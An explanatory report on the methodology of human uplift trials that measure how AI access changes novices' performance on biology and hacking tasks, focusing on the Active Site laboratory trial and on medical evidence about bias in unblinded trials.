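# Designing human uplift trials for dangerous capabilities when participants cannot be blinded

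## What is a human uplift trial, and why can its participants not be blinded?

A human uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups, or arms. The AI arm gets the system, and the control arm usually gets the internet without AI. Both arms attempt the same task, and the researchers compare their results. This report covers trials whose tasks bear on misuse, chiefly laboratory biology and hacking. Participants in some trials only write a plan, while those in others do the work by hand, as in the Active Site trial, the largest in a laboratory so far.

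In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name "uplift" a misnomer because it suggests a gain, while a trial can also find no change or a loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting meanings of the word. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next.

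### The decisions that draw on these trials

Benchmarks test a model on its own, so they provide little evidence of what a person could do with it, which regulators and developers increasingly need to know. As Paskov and colleagues note, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, laws passed in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and several developers have tied their own safeguards to risk thresholds.

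Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a trial feeds into such a decision. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the AI arm also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an advocacy group's comparison of AI developers. Anthropic then deployed Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, ASL-3, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The ASL-3 threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, as Ho and Berg explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). The trial was not the only basis for the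 decision, since Anthropic also ran expert red-teaming and several tests of virology knowledge.

The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Paskov and colleagues found signs of uplift trials in both companies' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Public documentation is evidently so thin that careful readers can disagree about who has run a trial.

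By 2026 the question had moved from novices towards experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recounts that Anthropic ran both human and automated evaluations of the model against this threshold and concluded that it fell short. The rewording affects trial design because comparing people with and without a tool can show whether it significantly helps them, but testing whether it substitutes for an expert requires a different comparison, on which a trial with novices bears only indirectly.

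*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of test runs with volunteers, argues that nobody yet uses the results of these trials for a go/no-go decision, so researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than seek statistical power. The Opus 4 case is hard to reconcile with that premise, because a developer has to choose between two levels of protection. Describing behaviour is useful, but it can't show what the same people would have done without the AI system.

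### How randomisation isolates an effect

In a hypothetical example, 200 volunteers attempt a task that each either completes or fails. Without AI, the half with relevant experience succeed 35% of the time and the other half succeed 5% of the time. AI access raises both rates by ten percentage points. If the volunteers could choose whether to use AI, and all the experienced ones but none of the others did, 45% of AI users would succeed, compared with 5% of the rest. Experience would account for 30 points of that 40-point gap.

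Random assignment puts about 50 experienced people in each arm, and 30 of 100 people succeed in the AI arm compared with 20 of 100 in the control arm. Experience no longer favours either arm, and on average neither does any other trait, including those nobody measured.

Researchers can express this uplift as a difference or as a risk ratio. The difference is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, here 1.5. Success rates of 3% and 2% would give the same risk ratio but a difference of only one point, so a reader needs both figures or the two raw rates. Chance also affects the measured uplift. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, and with ten per arm it would be far wider.

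All this assumes that nobody steers particular people into a particular arm. Allocation concealment guards against that by hiding the next assignment until a participant has enrolled. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on medicine's main reporting standard for randomised trials, stresses that concealment is always possible, even where blinding is not. It matters especially in an open-label trial, whose participants know their arm, because recruiters can see past assignments and try to guess the next. For example, if a trial assigns people in blocks of four, two to each arm, a recruiter who has seen two AI assignments and one control assignment in a block knows that the next person will be a control, and might hold back a promising volunteer. Large or randomly varying blocks make the next assignment harder to guess.

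### Four groups who can know, and what their knowledge distorts

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. It can apply to four groups:

- Participants, who may work harder, give up or leave.
- Staff who run the sessions, who may encourage one arm more than the other.
- Outcome assessors, who may judge borderline work more kindly.
- Analysts, who may pick the outcome or time point that flatters the result.

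Calling a trial "double blind" does not specify which groups were blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 "double blind" trials, whose researchers reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups.

Knowing who is in which arm can distort a trial's result in several ways. Performance bias arises when participants behave differently, or staff treat them differently, because they know the arm. Detection bias arises when assessors judge outcomes differently because they know it. Attrition is the loss of participants after randomisation, and it biases the comparison when the people who leave one arm differ from those who leave the other. Contamination is the use of the AI system, or a similar one, by people in the control arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more contamination in uplift trials than in drug trials, where control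 patients probably can't get the drug.

Here is what each could do to the example above, again with invented numbers.

| What happens | AI arm | Control arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.50 |
| Performance bias: four control participants who would have succeeded lose heart | 30% | 16% | 14 points | 1.88 |
| Detection bias: a judge who knows the arms passes five failures from the AI arm | 35% | 20% | 15 points | 1.75 |
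| Attrition: 20 control participants who would have failed leave before scoring | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 1.20 |
| Contamination: 20 control participants use a chatbot, and two more succeed | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 1.36 |

Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so nobody can treat an open-label result as a safe upper or lower bound without knowing which of them occurred. The analysis does not remove them afterwards. To estimate the effect of assignment, Cochrane, the organisation behind many of medicine's systematic reviews, recommends an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants by assigned arm, whatever they actually used. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but in the last row it keeps the 20 chatbot users in the control arm and gives an estimate of 8 points.

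These names for the biases come from Cochrane's older handbook. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019) dropped several of them as confusing and names each problem by its cause, such as "deviations from intended interventions". That heading also covers contamination. The older names are still useful because they separate what participants do from what assessors do.

### Why the participants always know

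A drug trial can hide the treatment because a tablet's chemistry works whether or not the patient knows what is in it, and a manufacturer can make a placebo that looks and tastes the same. Other treatments cannot be disguised this way. Cochrane observes that it is usually impossible to blind people to whether they have had major surgery. In psychotherapy and counselling, the patient takes part in the treatment. *Feasibility of Repeated Patient-Reported Outcome Collection and Trial Design Implications* describes a trial of education and counselling for adolescents with heart disease in which participants and clinicians knew the assignments, and the researchers could blind only the statistician.

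An AI system is another such treatment. Participants write the questions, read the answers and decide what to do with them, so they know they are using it. People in the control arm know just as surely that they are not.

A sham chatbot could not blind participants the way a sham operation can blind surgical patients. Participants would notice useless answers within a few questions, and a chatbot that gave useful answers would no longer be a sham. Researchers could hide which of two models a participant is using, but that trial would measure the difference between the models, not the effect of having AI at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state when blinding is impossible and report blinding separately for participants, staff, assessors and analysts.

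### Two effects a trial might be after

An estimand is the exact effect a trial sets out to estimate, which specifies what is being tested, on whom, and compared with what. A human uplift trial could estimate the effect of the information and reasoning the tool supplies, or the effect of having access to the tool, which includes any confidence or persistence participants gain from knowing they have it.

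Vaccine researchers have formalized this distinction because people who know they have been vaccinated may take more risks. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023), in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, use two variables. A is the treatment a person receives (1 for the vaccine, 0 for the control), and M is what the person is told about it (1 for "you have it", 0 for "you do not", −1 for nothing). Y(a, m) is the outcome under treatment a and message m, and E is the average over the population. A blinded trial compares E[Y(1, −1)] with E[Y(0, −1)]. Outside the trial, people know what they have had, so a policymaker needs the total effect, which compares E[Y(1, 1)] with E[Y(0, 0)].

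Separating the parts of that total takes a four-arm trial in which some people hear the opposite of the truth. Researchers have run such trials with nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. Suppose that, in the running example, people who wrongly believed they had AI help succeeded 23% of the time. The uplift would then split as follows:

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)] = (E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)]) + (E[Y(0, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)])

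10 points = 7 points from the tool + 3 points from the belief

No uplift trial can observe Y(0, 1), the outcome for someone who has no AI system but believes they do, because nobody believes for long that they are conversing with a system that isn't there. Stensrud and colleagues propose a less demanding method for vaccines: ask participants in an ordinary blinded trial which treatment they think they received, then compare people in different arms who share the same belief. This method requires each arm to include people with each belief. In an uplift trial, everyone knows whether they have the AI system, so the data can show only the combined effect of having it and knowing that they have it.

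*Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (2016) describes another method for unblinded medical trials. An extra "psychological treatment" shifts participants' expectations, which lets the analyst estimate the effect of expectation and subtract it. An uplift trial could try this by giving a random half of each arm an encouraging briefing. The method would work only if the briefing affected results through expectation alone, so it would fail if the briefing also taught people to write better prompts.

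How much the inability to blind participants matters depends on the decision the trial informs. Someone who turns to an AI system for help with a weapon will know they are using one, so for decisions about release or safeguards, the right thing to measure is probably the full effect of access, including the effect of knowing about it. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) similarly argues that even a perfectly blinded vaccine trial may estimate the wrong effect for a world in which people know whether they have been vaccinated. The tool's own contribution matters more when comparing models, because a new model with a strong reputation could outscore an older one partly because people expect more of it and persist longer.

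A trial also needs to define "access". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards, and these would be different treatments in a trial. Participants' training matters too. Most of the practitioners quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, thought that a test of a model's maximum capability should use participants who have had some AI training or already know such tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supplies a sentence template that makes researchers state these choices. For the example it would read: among these 200 volunteers on this task, assignment to this AI system raised the success rate by 10 points (95% confidence interval −2 to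 22), compared with internet access alone, over the study period. Any broader claim would need further evidence.

### What practitioners say about expectation

Paskov and colleagues asked people who run these trials what goes wrong. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, starting with researchers who had published trials and asking each interviewee to suggest others. Two researchers independently coded every transcript. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse in some form. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Fourteen of the 16 experts worked at US institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about practice inside the companies that commission much of this work.

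The interviews yielded nine challenges, which the researchers rated by how specific they are to language models. The possibility that the model changes without notice during the trial has hardly any precedent. Four other challenges have precedents, but the standard remedies fall short: choosing a control condition when AI is built into everyday software, participants' uneven skill with AI, contamination and the spread of AI-derived help between participants, and expectancy effects, meaning changes in performance caused by what people expect of the tool. The remaining four are familiar problems that are more acute in these trials: tasks that cover only some routes to harm, difficulty recruiting the right people, secrecy about methods, and interpreting results once models and users have changed.

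To address expectancy, the practitioners suggested blinding assessors and analysts, which Paskov and colleagues regard as a partial remedy. Of the nine families of solutions in the paper, only post-hoc analysis is listed as addressing expectancy. The researchers say that behaviour driven by expectation may be either a confound to minimise or an integral part of realistic AI use. These interpretations correspond closely to the two estimands, since expectation is a confound when measuring the tool's own contribution but part of the result when measuring the effect of access. Interviews can't show how large the effect of expectation is.

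That fits the AI arm better than the control arm. Cochrane counts a departure from the planned treatment as a source of bias when it arises from the experimental context, as when patients feel unlucky to be in the comparison group and seek the treatment elsewhere. The same test can be applied to changes in effort. An AI user's confidence would exist outside the trial, so its influence on effort is part of the effect of access. A control participant's disappointment would be a source of bias, because it comes from being randomly assigned to work without AI, which doesn't happen to people in ordinary life.

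## How did the largest laboratory trial handle participants who knew their group?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, tested 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them knew throughout the eight weeks whether they had AI, but almost none of the people who judged or analysed their work knew which participants had it.

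Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They worked alone on five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Pipetting served as a warm-up, and measuring RNA came last. Cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus formed the core sequence. Together, these three tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked.

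Participants in the control arm could use the internet, while those in the AI arm could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Luca Righetti, a co-author, wrote for the AI evaluator METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

### Training and assignment

All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using AI tools before the researchers assigned them to an arm. If only the AI arm had taken it, the trial would have measured the combined effect of training and access. Because the course came first, nobody took it knowing they would not use the tools in the trial. This order may also have had a drawback, because half the participants learned what the tools could do and then had to work without them.

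An independent statistician then assigned everyone in a single batch, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The program used random numbers from a public source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the researchers registered in advance the times from which the numbers would be taken. This prevented anyone from repeating the draw until it produced a convenient split, and it lets outsiders check the result. Because everyone was assigned at once, recruiters had no next assignment to guess. The statistician loaded the list directly into the study database, where staff could not see it.

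This procedure seems to have given no one a way to steer a promising volunteer into a particular arm, but the arms still differed somewhat by chance. Twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm, although scores for earlier biology experience were close (5.0 and 4.4 out of 30).

### Separate rooms and blocked sites

Participants in the two arms worked in separate rooms, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. In the control arm, filters on the devices and the network blocked AI sites, including the AI summaries on search pages. Participants could read online forums but not post, and they could not use email or messaging, which kept them from consulting an expert or a friend in the other arm during a session. Staff taught laboratory safety but gave no technical help.

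The separate rooms kept control participants from reading a neighbour's chatbot answers, but made it harder to blind staff. Hong and colleagues report that only two coordinators knew the assignments during data collection and assessment. According to Active Site, however, safety officers watched over participants throughout. Anyone who spent time in a room where people were questioning a chatbot would presumably have worked out which arm it was. The ban on technical help limited how much they could help one arm, but it would not have stopped them from being more encouraging in one room than in the other.

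The filters also worked only during sessions. At home, participants had their own phones, and only a rule kept them from studying or, in the control arm, from asking a chatbot about the day's problems. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven gave no data. Because the question asked people to admit to breaking a rule, four is best treated as a minimum. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Any hidden use that helped control participants would have made the AI arm's advantage look smaller than it was.

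### Keeping assessors and analysts from knowing

Each participant had a random four-letter code, which they kept secret and used only to hand in samples, and a nickname such as "Wise Wolf" for everything else, so staff could talk to participants without learning which samples were theirs. The two couriers who collected the samples knew the arm assignments but had no part in designing the trial, judging samples or analysing data. The team then mixed samples from both arms into common batches before assessing them, because a batch from a single room would have revealed its arm.

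Success depended on whether measurements, such as the share of living cells in a sample, met numerical thresholds. This left little room for lenient judging, even without blinding. Two tasks relied somewhat more on human checks because participants submitted their own data and staff verified it. Detection bias is still unlikely to explain any difference between the arms.

The researchers registered the trial before participants started. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but they did this and wrote the analysis code before learning who was in which arm. They also made several changes before learning this, including replacing the planned significance test with one suited to small counts. After the last session, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the volumes they had given participants made the original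 threshold unrealistic. They could not have chosen the new threshold to get a result they wanted, because they did not know which arm it would favour.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm. The table shows everyone's results by assigned arm.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
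|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

So few people completed the core sequence that two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. Cell culture came closest to a clear difference, with a P value of 0.059 on a one-sided test of whether the AI arm did better. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among people who met the trial's attendance rule, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on what they did after randomisation.

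The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect much smaller than the researchers had expected. From pilot simulations, they had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. Detecting a gap that wide with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result if the gap is real, takes about 75 people per arm. But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to roughly 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The main result is therefore evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

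The researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the true ratio is above 1. This estimate uses much more information than the nine completed sequences alone, but they chose the analysis only after low completion rates had become a problem, so it lacks the protection that the registered plan gave the main analysis.

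Most outside forecasters had expected far more participants to complete the core sequence. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the sequence. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the people with strong forecasting records were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

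Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded. Forecasters seem to treat such trials as evidence about real risk, so it matters whether participants' motivation could have affected the results.

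### Did the control arm lose heart?

In any open-label trial, control participants may try less hard because they are disappointed at not getting the treatment. This is called resentful demoralisation, and it would make AI look more useful than it is. They may instead try harder to match the treated group, which is called compensatory rivalry and would make AI look less useful than it is.

Dropout gives little sign that participants behaved differently because they knew their group. Twenty-five people did not meet the attendance rule, which required attending 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeding at all five tasks. Twelve were in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm, and two of those 13 withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the AI tools. Hong and colleagues kept all 25 in the main analysis and counted any task they had not completed as a failure. This avoids missing outcomes, but if many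 disappointed people had left the control arm, their departures would have appeared as uplift. That did not happen. None of the 25 completed the core sequence, and two from each arm succeeded at cell culture. Even so, people in the two arms could have left for different reasons. Participants also received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, and these payments can keep a discouraged person attending without making them work hard.

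The researchers measured effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. Average effort started at 5.7 in both arms and ended at 5.4 in the control arm and 5.1 in the AI arm. Average frustration started at 5.1 in both arms and ended at 4.5 in the control arm and 4.1 in the AI arm. These gaps are small given that individual scores varied by about two points around the averages, and effort did not fall faster in the control arm than in the AI arm.

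These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Participants filled in the questionnaire only for tasks they reported working on, so someone who got discouraged and stopped attempting cloning would have left no low score for it. The two arms also differed more on performance than on any other item. In the first week, the average rating for performance was 5.8 in the AI arm and 5.0 in the control arm, a gap of about half a standard deviation. It is unclear whether that reflects faster early progress, greater confidence or something else.

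Between weeks two and eight, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI arm became less convinced that it had. Hong and colleagues conclude from the similar workload scores that the AI arm was reacting to the limits of the tools, not the difficulty of the tasks. That seems right, and it suggests that any boost from high expectations wore off with use, which would make expectancy effects a smaller problem in an eight-week trial than in one that lasts an afternoon. Control participants had no such experience to correct their expectations. Their growing belief that they were missing something useful could have demoralised them, although the effort scores show no sign of this.

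The "baseline" survey took place at the fifth session, after assignment, so it is not a clean measure of what participants believed before they knew their arm. In that survey, participants in the two arms rated AI's usefulness almost equally, at 4.0 out of 5 in the control arm and 3.8 in the AI arm. Asking the same questions before randomisation as well would have shown whether learning the assignment had changed anyone's view.

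Demoralisation in the control arm can't explain why the AI arm didn't pull ahead on the core sequence, because it would have made the AI arm look better. Rivalry or secret AI use in the control arm could have hidden a benefit. For cell culture, where the AI arm did better, the concern is that demoralisation inflated the gap. That gap amounts to about ten people, so it would vanish if discouragement caused ten control participants to fail, and it would halve if discouragement caused five to fail. The similar effort scores make ten seem unlikely, but they can't rule out a few.

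### A lead in the early steps

The AI arm's most consistent advantage was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI arm. The exception was the final step of cloning. Using their model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

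This is also the result that open assignment could most easily distort. The first step of each task was reporting that one had started, and in three of the tasks the second was requesting materials. Participants who feel confident because they have AI will probably start more tasks and order supplies sooner, whether or not its advice is good. In the cloning task, the AI arm submitted its first requests faster than the control arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Either useful help in getting started or an expectancy effect would produce this pattern. Blinding the assessors does not help distinguish the two, because the arms differed in what participants chose to do.

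The effect of access includes such confidence, so the distinction matters little when estimating that effect. The later steps depended on measured samples, so they are better evidence of what the tools themselves contributed.

The AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but some people hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, though people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would mask a benefit. The AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Writing for METR, Righetti argues that trials like this could understate real-world capability if participants are slow to learn how to use AI, but that nobody yet knows whether they understate or overstate it overall.

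Researchers can use chat transcripts to see what went wrong without relying on anyone's account of their motivation. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared the AI arm's conversations with the participants' laboratory notebooks. They focused on one part of the cloning task, choosing the right components and method, which people could do entirely on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, but many of them had ordered several components, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong components and another four used the wrong method.

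That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the failures to wrong advice from the models, which explains much of the AI arm's poor cloning results without reference to effort or morale. Their recount also shows that some people got credit for requesting correct materials when they had simply ordered widely. Because these counts cover only the AI arm, they can't show whether control participants did the same.

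Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. After seeing the 2025 results, but before this reanalysis, the forecasters did not expect much change. Their median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

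## How much does a lack of blinding distort results?

Medical researchers have tried since the 1990s to measure how much a trial's result shifts when people know who is getting which treatment, and their answers conflict. Those who compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment have mostly found small differences or none, but those who compared people within a single trial, some of whom knew the treatment and some of whom did not, found large ones. People designing uplift trials need a rough estimate of this shift. In Active Site's trial, for example, if discouragement prevented ten successes in the control arm, that would account for the AI arm's whole lead in cell culture.

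### Two ways of measuring the distortion

The between-trial method compares the average results of blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. It can include hundreds of trials, but the unblinded ones may also differ from the blinded ones in size, patients or quality of care.

The within-trial method avoids most of that problem. In some trials, two people judge the same patient, and only one of them knows which treatment the patient received. In others, researchers randomly assign patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. Few researchers run such trials, and the treatments they study may not be typical.

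Both methods can express the distortion as a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of people who fail divided by the number who succeed. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in the treated arm divided by the odds of failure in the control arm, so a value below 1 means the treatment helped. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, and a value below 1 means the lack of blinding made the treatment look better than it was.

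In the earlier hypothetical trial with 100 people per arm, 30 succeed with AI and 20 without. If a judge who knows which arm each person was in wrongly passes five failures from the AI arm, the measured uplift rises from 10 to 15 percentage points.

- Blinded judge: (70/30) ÷ (80/20) = 0.583
- Unblinded judge: (65/35) ÷ (80/20) = 0.464
- Ratio of odds ratios: 0.464 ÷ 0.583 = 0.80

Researchers would call this a 20% exaggeration of the odds ratio, but the uplift itself has grown by half, from 10 percentage points to 15. Percentages like this 20% can therefore make the distortion seem smaller than it is.

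### MetaBLIND: no average difference between trials

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), a study known as MetaBLIND, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded trials. They selected 142 meta-analyses, containing 1,153 trials, from 1,042 Cochrane reviews. Each meta-analysis included at least one blinded and one unblinded trial. Earlier researchers had mostly compared trials labelled "double blind" with all others, which can't show whose blinding mattered. Moustgaard and colleagues classified the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors separately, and wrote to some trial authors when a report was unclear.

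| Whose blinding differed | How the trials recorded outcomes | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reports by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
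| Healthcare providers | Reports by blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | Assessors' subjective judgments | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

All five estimates are close to 1. The result surprised the researchers, who still recommend blinding wherever feasible until someone replicates the study.

The comparison of patients whose outcomes came from blinded observers is the closest to an uplift trial like Active Site's. Its estimate of 0.98 implies almost no bias, but the interval is wide, from 0.69 to 1.39. In the hypothetical trial, where the true success rates are 30% with AI and 20% without, a ratio of 0.69 would make the AI arm's rate look like 38%, and a ratio of 1.39 would make it look like 24%. The data are therefore compatible with unblinded trials reporting, on average, anywhere from 4 to 18 percentage points of uplift when the true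 uplift is 10.

An average near 1 could also result from large biases in opposite directions that cancel out. This could plausibly happen in uplift trials, because a demoralised control arm inflates the measured uplift and a competitive one shrinks it. Moustgaard and colleagues tried to estimate how much the bias varied between trials, but they had too little information to tell.

### Large differences within trials

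*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. The trials had 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes called for judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The pooled ratio of odds ratios, unblinded to blinded, was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A judge with that much bias, all of it in favour of the AI arm, would raise the hypothetical 30% success rate to 40% and double the uplift.

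The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. They were lenient towards both, and the bias came from the difference. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of only 3% would have removed the bias from a trial. High agreement between two graders is therefore poor evidence that neither favours an arm.

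The main evidence on how patients' knowledge of their group distorts results comes from Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*. They found 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that allowed a within-trial comparison. Ten of these tested real acupuncture against both no acupuncture and a sham version that the researchers presented to patients as another genuine treatment. Comparing real with sham acupuncture gives a blinded estimate, and comparing real acupuncture with none gives an unblinded one. Across the 12 trials, patients who knew their group exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71) when they reported their own symptoms. Bias of this size would more than double a treatment effect of 0.5, which conventionally counts as medium.

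In the acupuncture trials, the real treatment cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

(real − none) − (real − sham) = sham − none

The remaining difference is between people who wrongly believe they have had the treatment and people who know they have not. Stensrud and colleagues write this as E[Y(0, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)], the part of the effect that no uplift trial can observe. The measured difference also includes any physical effect of the sham needles. It combines the effects of hope in the sham group and disappointment in the untreated group. Only the disappointment would count as bias in an uplift trial that estimates the effect of access, so the 0.56 would overstate the bias even if acupuncture trials were otherwise comparable to uplift trials.

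Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 meta-epidemiological studies, 34 between-trial and seven within-trial. For subjective outcomes, they estimated a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors, with high certainty. For patient-reported outcomes, they estimated a ratio of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for unblinded patients, with moderate certainty. Inadequate allocation concealment had a smaller effect, with a ratio of 0.92.

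The ratio of 0.36 that Wang and colleagues report for patients is probably not new evidence, because it seems to rest on the same 12 patient-blinding trials that gave the difference of 0.56 standard deviations, most of them trials of acupuncture. Converting the 0.56 to a log odds ratio in the standard way, by multiplying it by π/√3, gives a ratio of 0.36 with an interval of 0.28 to 0.48, exactly as they report. They also judged the effect of blinding to be uncertain for other kinds of outcome, which include most of what laboratory uplift trials measure.

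### Why the two methods disagree

Confounding is the obvious weakness of between-trial comparisons. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* describes two trials of hormone therapy in Estonia, one blinded and one unblinded, in which researchers assigned women to a group before inviting them to join. The two trials attracted different volunteers. Women who joined the placebo arm had a lower risk of cerebrovascular disease than women who were assigned to it and did not join, but there was no such gap in the untreated arm of the unblinded trial. A comparison of the two trials' results would therefore partly have reflected differences between the women who joined them.

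The direction of confounding is less clear. Moustgaard and colleagues expect it mostly to exaggerate the effect of blinding, because unblinded trials tend to have other flaws that also favour the treatment. Adjusting separately for allocation concealment, missing data and trial size barely changed their results. But they note that unblinded trials may more often test a treatment under everyday conditions, where patients benefit less, which would hide a real bias from the lack of blinding.

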